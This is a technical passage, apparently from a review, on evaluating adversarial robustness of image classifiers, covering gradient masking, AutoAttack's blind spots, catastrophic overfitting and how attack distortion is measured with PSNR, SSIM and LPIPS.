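The inner maximisation searches only inside the training box, so adversarial training does not directly teach the network to resist larger changes. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at a range of budgets. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, where they trained with a budget of 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3.

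Some such drop is unavoidable, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, and a classifier can do no better than guess which digit it was.

CIFAR-10 seems to show no such sudden drop. In the *SORA* measurements, accuracy under PGD fell by three to four percentage points for each extra brightness level from 5/255 to 17/255. If the network was trained with the usual budget of 8/255, the decline stayed steady past that budget, and the network kept some robustness at twice the budget. By contrast, AutoAttack at 4/255 fooled Lorenz and colleagues' normally trained network on every image.

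FGSM's success rate falls further behind PGD's over the same range, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate robustness to perturbations larger than the training budget.

An attack that uses a different norm from the one used in training can also make changes the network was not trained to resist. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ limit. A success rate for an adversarially trained network therefore means little without the size and norm of both the training and test budgets.

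### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unmodified images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on these images from 95.2% to 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' wide network, and by 9.2 percentage points for Yi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Bunzel estimated the loss of clean accuracy for 186 RobustBench networks by comparing each with the published accuracy of a normally trained network. For about half of the networks, no figure existed for the same architecture, so he used one for a similar architecture. The table shows average clean and robust accuracies and the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

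| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack robust accuracy | Loss, same or similar architecture | Loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These estimates may be too low for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, because about a quarter of the robust networks there used extra training data. A network trained normally on the same data would probably have done better than the published baseline. The baselines also come from many sources with different training recipes, so the averages are more reliable than the figure for any single network.

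Lower accuracy on clean images could also reduce an attack's success rate without raising robust accuracy. This could happen if the trained classifier misclassifies the most fragile images even before the attack.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. Yi and colleagues argue that adversarial training distorts the classifier most when it uses changes unlike any variation found in real images. Their method estimates the directions in which real images vary and scores each adversarial change by how much of it lies along them. It then trains on the attacked versions of the highest-scoring half of each batch and on the original images for the other half.

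On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 81.53% to 83.47% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89% to 36.58%. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

Training on more unmodified images should raise clean accuracy whichever images are chosen. To test whether the choice mattered, Yi and colleagues reversed it on simulated data, attacking the images their method would have left unmodified. Both clean and robust accuracy were lower than with the original choice in every setting they tried.

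## Why do the attacks sometimes disagree by tens of percentage points?

On soundly trained networks, the attacks' success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points. On some others, one attack succeeds on almost no images while another succeeds on all of them. The usual cause is gradient masking, which makes a network look robust to attacks that rely on its gradients.

Croce and Hein found large disagreements on several published CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracies in percent at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The "claimed" column gives the figure from the paper that proposed each network.

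| Network | Clean accuracy | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
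| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

Every attack except targeted APGD fails badly on at least one of these networks. In their worst cases, APGD with cross-entropy is 89 percentage points behind the best single attack, Square Attack is 71 behind and FAB is 59 behind. Targeted APGD is never more than 12 points behind. Across all 49 deterministic networks in the study, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to more than 10 points below the claimed robust accuracy on 13 networks and more than 30 points below it on eight.

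The sets of images that the attacks break also overlap less here than on soundly trained networks. On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB was the strongest single attack, but the other three broke 217 images that it missed.

### Gradients that vanish

APGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 404 of the 9,352 images that Pang and colleagues' network classified correctly, while targeted APGD with the DLR loss succeeded on all 9,352. The attacks also differ in their use of targets, but the loss accounts for nearly all of the gap, because untargeted APGD with DLR already reduced robust accuracy to 0.49%.

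PGD with cross-entropy loss can fail when large logits make the gradient round to zero. This happened with Atzmon and colleagues' network until Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000). The division didn't make the network any easier to fool, but it gave PGD a usable gradient again.

With the original logits, APGD with cross-entropy broke 163 of the 10,000 test images, while targeted APGD with DLR broke 4,014. The figure Atzmon and colleagues reported was only three points above AutoAttack's, so their evaluation must have largely avoided the problem. Lower numerical precision makes the problem worse, because half precision rounds small numbers to zero much sooner than single precision does.

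### Gradients that point the wrong way

A gradient can also be large but still lead an attack away from the adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the network's output jump.

A made-up margin shows why this defeats a gradient attack. Let

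$$m(t) = 0.3 + t - 0.2\lfloor 10t \rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. The margin rises with slope 1 along each stretch of length 0.1, then drops by 0.2 at the end of it. Overall it falls as $t$ grows, reaching −0.2 at $t = 0.5$, where the classifier is wrong. But the slope is +1 wherever it exists, so a gradient attack heads towards negative $t$, where the margin gets larger.

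FAB does no better. At the original image, the margin is 0.3 and its slope is 1, so FAB estimates that the decision boundary is at $t = -0.3$, where the true margin is 0.6. Square Attack compares outputs instead of slopes, so it finds the error if it happens to try $t = 0.5$.

On the real network, FAB failed on every image. The two APGD attacks did better, probably because the real gradients are not wrong everywhere, but Square Attack beat both. Even AutoAttack's robust accuracy of 18.50% was too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

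Other networks seem to have such an uneven loss surface that the choice of target class also matters. On a network by Zhang and Xu, robust accuracy under APGD was 71.40% with cross-entropy, 49.40% with untargeted DLR and 37.54% with targeted DLR.

An attack can also perform poorly because of its objective. The margin loss combines the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one, and if one of these has a much larger gradient, the attack mostly follows that gradient and makes little use of the other. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods with an accompanying test framework, calls this imbalanced gradients. It describes an attack designed to handle the two terms separately, which outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

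### Networks trained on FGSM images

Adversarial training can produce a network that resists one attack but not another. In catastrophic overfitting, a network in single-step adversarial training suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with random-start FGSM at a budget of 16/255, and this happened in the ninth epoch (pass through the training data).

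The earlier curve $m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2$ shows how this can happen. FGSM steps over the dip, so the attacked image is easier to classify than the original, and training on it leaves the dip in place. Lin calls such images abnormal adversarial examples and closely links their emergence to the collapse. According to Lin, training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. This feedback would explain why the failure is so sudden.

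Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose a different trigger: the gradient becomes concentrated in a few colour values. They measure this with

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $d$ the number of colour values and $\theta$ the angle between the gradient and its signs. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image are equal in size, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is 3,072 and the angle is zero. If 100 equal slopes dominate and the rest are negligible, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is about 100 and the angle is about 80 degrees. FGSM then spends most of its change on colour values that hardly affect the loss.

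In their CIFAR-10 experiment, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began, but the timing alone doesn't show which caused which. A training method that moves away from the L∞ norm when the gradient becomes concentrated prevented catastrophic overfitting even in runs of 200 epochs, which is better evidence that the concentration helps cause it.

They also compared training methods on ImageNet. The table gives a ResNet-50's robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

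| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Mehouachi and Jabari's method | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Between 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training goes from competitive to useless. Clean accuracy gives no hint of this: it was 48.50% at 4/255 and 48.55% at 6/255. (The first three rows come from earlier work, so small differences from the last row may reflect the setup.)

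The random start in RS-FGSM delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues published with this method. But de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) report in *Make Some Noise* that RS-FGSM already fails at that budget in their own CIFAR-10 runs. The budget is probably near the method's limit, where training details determine whether it works.

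De Jorge and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the final projection onto the ε-box, which can remove much of the step and leave a change closer to random noise. Their N-FGSM skips the projection and uses stronger noise, and it avoided the collapse at large budgets in their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Restoring the projection lowered robust accuracy, and catastrophic overfitting returned when the noise was too weak.

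Label leaking is another way for a network to do well against FGSM without becoming robust. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes can reveal that label. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, labels $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$. With the logistic loss,

$$\nabla_x \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right) = \frac{-y\,w}{1 + e^{y\,w^\top x}}, \qquad \eta = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

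FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of the first class and the opposite pattern to every image of the second. A network trained on these images can learn to recognise the two patterns and ignore the photographs. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but the patterns produced by a single step from a known starting point may still be regular enough to learn.

A network that does this can classify FGSM images more accurately than unmodified ones. It hasn't learned to resist other changes in the ε-box, so PGD can still fool it. Computing the FGSM gradient for the class the network predicts, instead of the correct class, keeps the true label out of the attack.

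Networks trained on multi-step attacks can also mask gradients. According to Talluri, an ICLR 2025 paper by Li and colleagues found that TRADES can do this under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness-penalty weight. But on the TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack and APGD with cross-entropy differed by only 2.2 points, which gives no sign of strong masking.

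### When AutoAttack overstates robustness

AutoAttack corrects many of these errors, but a defence can defeat all four of its attacks. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such a defence from ordinary components. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and adversarially trained only that network, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate.

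On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-18 with this front end kept its clean accuracy of 91%. Its accuracy was 88% under fifty-step PGD with five restarts, 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, and 1% under Square Attack. The full AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it would have shown that the defence fails. The design doesn't obviously block gradients, since the front end is differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through a network.

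Because the front end barely alters the image, an attacker can easily bypass it by computing the gradient of the classifier alone and using that to change the input to the whole system. PGD with this gradient reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to zero.

Boytsov and colleagues then used classifiers already adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. They also built a version that picks one of three such networks at random for each prediction. The table shows accuracies on 500 images at a budget of 8/255. The last column is for images made against the classifier without its front end.

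| Defence | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

AutoAttack's estimate is almost 26 points too high even for the single network, and more than 72 points too high for the random version. A figure of 90.8% would be far above any genuine result at this budget.

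Choosing a network at random defeats Square Attack, which keeps a change if the margin falls, because the margin may have fallen only because a different network was used. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1% on a single ResNet-18 without a front end, but only to 76% on a random choice of three. PGD reduced it to 2% on the same three, since the networks shared an architecture and one image tended to fool them all. Stopping both kinds of attack required masked gradients and randomness together.

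Randomness alone doesn't always defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends. In one case ordinary PGD left 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left 29%, which was about the member networks' average accuracy under PGD. Croce and Hein likewise cut the accuracy of JEM-10, a randomised classifier, from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%. But according to Boytsov and colleagues, the AutoAttack software's version for randomised networks contains only gradient attacks, without the gradient-free check in the original paper.

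Diffusion-based purification raises similar problems. The defender uses an image-generating model to remove the adversarial change before classification, often by adding random noise and removing it over many steps. An attacker has to compute gradients through all those steps and allow for the noise, but earlier evaluations often used approximate gradients or too few random samples. Talluri describes a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Kassis and colleagues in which such defences failed once the attack computed gradients properly and accounted for the noise, even when the defender took a majority vote over several purified copies.

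Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) agree in *AMRM-Pure* that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Their best purifier has a CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 75.83% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but 62.13% under 200-step PGD that averages 20 gradients per step. The gap is about 10 points on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The choice of attack changes how the purifier compares with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the purifier scores 75.83%, about 12 points above the 63.35% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the paper's table. But AutoAttack is unreliable for this kind of defence, according to the paper. If each defence is tested with the stronger of the two attacks for its type, the purifier scores 62.13%, slightly below the adversarially trained network.

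These cases support the argument for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. Boytsov and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues with this argument. Tramèr and colleagues also noted several models whose robustness AutoAttack had overestimated and whose accuracy was nearly zero under adaptive attacks. But adaptive attacks take skill and time, and a poor one can miss a weakness as easily as a standard attack can.

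Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, and the failures above are consistent with that claim. Low accuracy under AutoAttack proves that a defence is not robust, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence of robustness for a defence with a front end, a random component or a purifier than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

### Warning signs

A paper's own results can suggest that its evaluation is unreliable. FGSM should not succeed more often than PGD at the same budget. If it does, either the network masks its gradients or the attack is faulty, as was probably the case in Pham and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is a sign of label leaking or catastrophic overfitting.

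A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one by much, so when it does, that can be a sign that the white-box attack is failing. On CIFAR-10 at the two budgets in the first table, AutoAttack lowered the claimed robustness of ten networks by more than 10 points, and Square Attack had beaten APGD with cross-entropy on six of them. It did so on only one of the other 18, Atzmon and colleagues' network, where cross-entropy had failed. The sign is therefore useful, but it missed four of the ten. It is less informative on MNIST, where Square Attack usually does best even on sound networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, it beat both forms of APGD by two points.

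Robust accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. At a budget of 1 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so any remaining accuracy means the attack failed. The accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' front-end models did not fall to zero, and it declined much more slowly than that of adversarially trained networks.

High clean accuracy alongside high claimed robustness also used to suggest that the robustness was overstated. In Croce and Hein's study, the five CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with clean accuracy above 91% were all at least 15 points less robust than claimed. The best current networks do achieve both, so the combination is now weaker evidence of overstatement.

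With access to the network, an evaluator can count the zeros in its gradients, divide the logits by a constant and compare cross-entropy with DLR. Another check, the first-order stationarity condition, measures how much an attack could still gain if the loss were linear around its final image $x'$:

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \sum_i g_i\,(x'_i - x_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $x'$, leaving aside the limits of the pixel range. A large value means the attack stopped before reaching a peak of the loss. A small one is less informative, because the formula also gives zero when the gradient has vanished. Talluri uses this condition with a faster screening measure and reports that 92% of the configurations they flagged did mask gradients. That figure leaves out any masked networks the screening missed.

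Finally, the evaluator should classify the same image several times. If the answers vary, the network has a random component, perhaps by accident. In the neural network library PyTorch, for example, a model left in training mode may still apply dropout, which randomly disables some of its units at each prediction.

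## How much does each attack distort the image?

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack usually cause about the same pixel error at the same L∞ budget, because each moves most colour values most of the way to the limit. The differences are much larger when the attacks must reach the same success rate, because a stronger attack can do so with a smaller budget.

### What the budget fixes

Write $\delta_i$ for the change to colour value $i$, and $\rho$ for the average of $(\delta_i/\varepsilon)^2$ over all $d$ values. For images in $[0,1]$, PSNR and the L2 size of the change are then

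$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}\varepsilon - 10\log_{10}\rho, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d\rho}.$$

No pixel value can change by more than ε, so $\rho$ is at most 1 and the first term is a lower bound on PSNR. This bound is 30.07 dB at ε = 8/255 and rises by about 6 dB each time ε is halved, to 36.09 dB at 4/255 and 42.11 dB at 2/255.

FGSM gives nearly the lowest PSNR possible for a given ε, because it changes almost every value by the full ε. Suppose one value in 20 is already pure black or white and clipping undoes the change to half of those. Then $\rho$ is 0.975, and at ε = 8/255 PSNR rises only to 30.18 dB. The L2 size of the change to a CIFAR-10 image is 1.72, compared with a maximum of 1.74.

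PGD can leave a value short of the limit because the sign of its slope may change between steps. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a value that starts 3 levels above its original and then gets the signs +, +, −, +, −, −, + ends 5 levels above it. The random start alone, drawn uniformly from the box, has $\rho = 1/3$ and a PSNR of 34.8 dB. PGD images normally have a PSNR between that and the floor.

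### PGD and AutoAttack on the same networks

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) measured image quality for both attacks on several adversarially trained networks. The table shows its results for a CIFAR-10 network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained to resist L∞ attacks. The averages cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The image counts are calculated from the robust accuracies on the 1,000 test images.

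| Attack and budget | Images broken | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞, 0.03 | 208 | 31.27 dB | 0.956 | 0.0076 |
| AutoAttack, L∞, 0.03 | 256 | 30.95 dB | 0.953 | 0.0085 |
| PGD, L2, 0.5 | 180 | 40.89 dB | 0.993 | 0.0010 |
| AutoAttack, L2, 0.5 | 241 | 40.89 dB | 0.993 | 0.0010 |

With an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, the lowest possible PSNR is 30.46 dB. PGD's PSNR is 0.8 dB above this minimum and AutoAttack's is 0.5 dB above it. The root-mean-square change is about 91% of the budget under PGD and 94% under AutoAttack. If the changes smaller than the budget are spread evenly over the allowed range, about 74% of pixel values change by the full budget under PGD and 84% under AutoAttack.

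AutoAttack probably gets closer to the limit because APGD starts with steps as wide as the allowed range, which move pixel values straight to its edges. FAB looks for smaller changes but hardly affects the average, because it runs after APGD and adds few adversarial images.

The gap was similar on the other networks. AutoAttack's PSNR was 0.40 dB lower than PGD's on a CIFAR-10 network trained against several norms at once, 0.34 dB lower on CIFAR-100, and 0.57 dB lower on an ImageNet network at a budget of 0.015.

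AutoAttack's LPIPS of 0.0410 in the ImageNet test is probably a mistake. It is more than a hundred times PGD's 0.0003, although the two attacks have similar SSIM scores (0.965 for AutoAttack and 0.971 for PGD). Tran and colleagues' attack has a slightly lower SSIM than AutoAttack but an LPIPS of only 0.0005. The AutoAttack figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence that AutoAttack does more perceptual damage.

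The norm affects distortion far more than the choice between PGD and AutoAttack does. On Rebuffi and colleagues' network, AutoAttack succeeded on almost as many images under the L2 limit as under the L∞ limit (241 and 256), with about 10 dB less distortion. Under the L2 limit, PGD and AutoAttack both have a PSNR of 40.89 dB. This is the PSNR of a change with an L2 norm of 0.5, the maximum allowed, so both attacks use the whole L2 budget on essentially every image.

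Some of this advantage arises because PSNR is an L2 measure, so it penalises L∞ attacks for making a small change to every pixel. But SSIM and LPIPS also favour the L2 images here. (The comparison depends on the network and the budgets. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against several norms, the L2 version of AutoAttack left 65.9% robust accuracy and the L∞ version 44.1%.)

### FGSM and PGD at equal and unequal budgets

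Comparisons of FGSM with PGD are easy to misread if the budgets (ε) differ. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) attacked 1,000 images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They highlight an average LPIPS of 0.560 for FGSM and 0.449 for PGD, but they used an ε of 0.1 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD.

The table compares the attacks at equal ε. The last column is PGD's total pixel change divided by FGSM's. The total for each image is the sum of its pixel increases or the sum of its pixel decreases, whichever is larger.

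| ε | LPIPS, FGSM | LPIPS, PGD | PGD's change as a share of FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.560 | 0.119 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.991 | 0.287 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 1.211 | 0.449 | 24% |

At ε = 0.1, FGSM's LPIPS score is almost five times PGD's. FGSM scores above 0.3, which Asghar and colleagues treat as clearly different from the original image, while PGD scores below 0.2, which they treat as similar.

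These values of ε are probably not on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, FGSM at ε = 0.1 should move colour values by 10% of their range, but its total implies an average change of about 2.3%, or 5.8/255. Programs for ImageNet often divide colour values by roughly 0.225 before passing them to the network, and an ε of 0.1 in those units would be 2.3% of the original range. If these values use those units, PGD's largest budget was about 17/255.

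FGSM's total change to the image grows almost exactly in proportion to ε, as expected if every pixel value changes by the full ε. This holds even at ε = 17/255, so the experiment may not have clipped the images to the valid pixel range. Clipping would have removed part of the change from very dark and very bright pixels.

PGD used much less of its budget here than in Tran and colleagues' tests. A random start over the full allowed range would by itself produce about half of FGSM's total change, so this PGD probably started at or near the original image. If it then took ten steps of ε/10, a pixel value whose gradient kept the same sign would change by the full ε, while one whose gradient sign was random at each step would change by about a quarter of ε on average, close to the 24% in the table. This would also fit the higher share at small ε, because gradients change less over short distances.

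That explanation is a guess based on the totals. The table also has no success rates, so it doesn't show whether PGD's less distorted images fooled the network as often as FGSM's.

*Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) reported the opposite order, with PGD distorting images more than FGSM. On what appears to be MNIST, FGSM had a PSNR of 22.5 dB and an SSIM of 0.89, while PGD had 13.5 dB and 0.62. But the paper gives a perturbation budget only for FGSM, 0.1, at which PSNR cannot fall below 20 dB. PGD's result would be impossible at that budget but plausible at 0.3, where the minimum is 10.5 dB.

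Both MNIST results would then be about 2.5 to 3 dB above their floors. This makes sense for handwritten digits because most of the image is black, and an attack can't make black pixels darker. If half the changes would darken black pixels, they have no effect, which halves the squared error and raises PSNR by 3 dB. PGD's extra distortion would then come entirely from a larger budget.

Other figures in the paper are harder to explain. FGSM's PSNR is 18.6 dB on CIFAR-10, 9.0 dB on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 dB on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, all below the 20 dB floor. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, has a PSNR of 2.6 dB, equivalent to changing a typical pixel by 74% of its range. These results reflect faults in the measurement more than the distortion the attacks cause.

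Attacks with the same L∞ budget can get different perceptual scores. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 23 transfer attacks, which build an image against one network to fool another, on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. The attacks' scores on measures such as SSIM and LPIPS varied widely, and by these measures all 23 were easier to notice than ordinary PGD.

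Attacks can also fool the measures of image similarity. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took sets of three images in which every human judge had agreed which of two distorted versions was closer to the original. They then used FGSM and PGD to attack the similarity measure, and very small changes could reverse its ranking. This worked on every measure they tested, including LPIPS and older ones that use no neural network. Attacks on a classifier don't target the measure, so the effect should usually be smaller, but a small difference in LPIPS between two attacks is still weak evidence that one produces better-looking images.

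### Which images go into the average

Tran and colleagues average only over images that were successfully attacked, so PGD's figures describe about 208 images and AutoAttack's about 256. PGD failed on the extra images, which may need larger changes. AutoAttack could therefore have worse average figures even if it distorted every image that both attacks succeeded on by the same amount as PGD.

The PSNR floor limits how much this can explain. Suppose AutoAttack broke all 208 of PGD's images with the same distortion as PGD, and another 48 with the largest distortion the budget allows. Its average would be

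$$\frac{208 \times 31.27 + 48 \times 30.46}{256} = 31.12 \text{ dB}.$$

The actual average was 30.95 dB, so the extra images account for at most half of the 0.32 dB gap. Unless the two sets of broken images overlap much less than usual, AutoAttack must also have added more distortion to the images that both attacks broke. Averaging over only those images would have measured this directly.

Averaging over all test images causes a larger problem, because programs differ in what they return when an attack fails. A slightly modified copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face returns an image unchanged if no attack succeeds on it or if the network misclassified it from the start. Many PGD programs return the changed image whether or not it fools the network, as does Tran and colleagues' generalisation of PGD.

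On Rebuffi and colleagues' network, this difference in how the attacks return failed images would reverse the ranking. AutoAttack changed 256 of the 1,000 images, with an average LPIPS of 0.0085. Counting the other 744 images, which would each score 0, lowers the average to 0.0022. A PGD program that returned all 1,000 images changed would average about 0.0076, assuming it distorted its failures as much as its successes. AutoAttack's average would be less than a third of PGD's only because AutoAttack failed on most of the images and returned them unchanged.

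Unchanged images cause a different problem for PSNR. An unchanged image has no error, so its PSNR is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Averaging the squared errors before taking the logarithm avoids this, but it would give AutoAttack about 36.9 dB here, 6 dB higher than for only the images it changed. Even when every image has changed, the two ways of averaging can give different results. Two images with PSNRs of 30 and 50 dB have an average PSNR of 40 dB, but their average squared error corresponds to only 33 dB.

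It is fairer to compare attacks at the same success rate, giving each the perturbation budget ε it needs to reach that rate. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) shows its attacked images twice, once with the same ε for every method and once with ε set separately for each method so that about half the attacks succeed.

The paper also compares three versions of its own attack, which penalise the L∞, L2 or L1 size of the change. They have similar success rates, between 42% and 45%, but PSNR ranges from 28.4 to 29.5 dB and LPIPS from 0.198 to 0.258. The L∞ version is best on both of those measures and worst on NIQE, which judges how natural an image looks without seeing the original. (All three have more pixel error than FGSM at ε = 0.1 in Asghar and colleagues' test, where PSNR works out at about 33 dB, yet their LPIPS is less than half as high. LPIPS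 scores from different papers are hard to compare.)

On Lorenz and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack at 2/255 succeeded about as often as FGSM at 8/255. At these roughly equal success rates, FGSM's PSNR would be close to 30 dB, while AutoAttack's would be at least 42 dB. At an equal budget, the two attacks' PSNRs would differ by perhaps half a decibel.

PGD's advantage over FGSM seems to be much smaller on adversarially trained networks. In the *SORA* measurements, PGD at 9/255 reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 45.9%. Judging from its results at neighbouring budgets, FGSM would have needed about 11/255 to do the same, a difference of less than 2 dB.

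### How much distortion a normal network requires

A fixed-budget attack limits its change to the image but doesn't minimize it, so it can cause far more distortion than is needed to fool the network. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured this excess on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. Ordinary PGD with a budget of only 2/255 fooled the network on every image, with an average PSNR of 43.72 dB. At 8/255, PGD would typically give no more than 30 to 35 dB, so most of the usual distortion on such a network is unnecessary.

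Even a perturbation smaller than 2/255 was enough to fool the network. PGD-Imp, Li and colleagues' modified version of PGD, starts from the original image and takes very small steps that grow steadily. The steps add up to ε, so the attack doesn't need to project the image onto the ε-box. It also rounds the image to whole brightness levels after each step and stops as soon as the rounded version fools the network.

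With a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps, the first step is about 0.0016 levels and the last about 0.16. No colour value can move half a level before the 25th step, so rounding before then undoes the entire change. The attack stopped after 34 steps on average, when a value could have moved at most 0.94 levels. This fits the reported L∞ size of 1/255, the smallest nonzero change an 8-bit image can hold.

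Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately at a budget of 2/255:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate | L2 size | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 2.53 | 43.72 dB | 0.9853 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100% | 2.44 | 44.03 dB | 0.9873 |
| PGD with growing steps | 99.9% | 1.75 | 46.99 dB | 0.9952 |
| PGD with early stopping | 100% | 1.60 | 47.77 dB | 0.9937 |
| PGD-Imp (both changes) | 99.9% | 0.86 | 53.29 dB | 0.9990 |

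Taking ten times as many ordinary steps barely reduces the distortion, because the attack still doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Early stopping reduces the L2 change by about a third, and adding growing steps removes almost half of what remains.

The starting budget then hardly matters. With a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255, PGD-Imp had a PSNR of 52.93 dB and a success rate of 100%. Changing every colour value by one level would give a PSNR of 48.13 dB. PGD-Imp's PSNR is 4.8 dB higher, which means that it changed only about a third of the values. An FGSM image at 8/255 has about 14 times the root-mean-square error of a PGD-Imp image.

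Results were similar on VGG-19, MobileNet-V2 and WideResNet-50, with success rates of at least 99.9% and L2 sizes between 0.90 and 0.99. These sizes are upper limits on the smallest change needed for a successful attack, since an attack designed to minimise the L2 norm might find smaller changes.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training has little effect on the size of the change that a fixed-budget attack makes. Ten-step PGD at 2/255 on the normal ResNet-50 produced a root-mean-square change of about 83% of the budget, compared with about 91% on Tran and colleagues' adversarially trained networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks also differed in budget and number of steps, so training may not have caused the difference. If it did, the reason would be that training makes the loss smoother, so gradients keep their sign from step to step and push more pixel values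 to the limit.

Training has a much larger effect on the smallest change that fools the classifier. The budget at which an attack succeeds on half the images is an upper bound on the median smallest change, since a better attack might need a smaller change.

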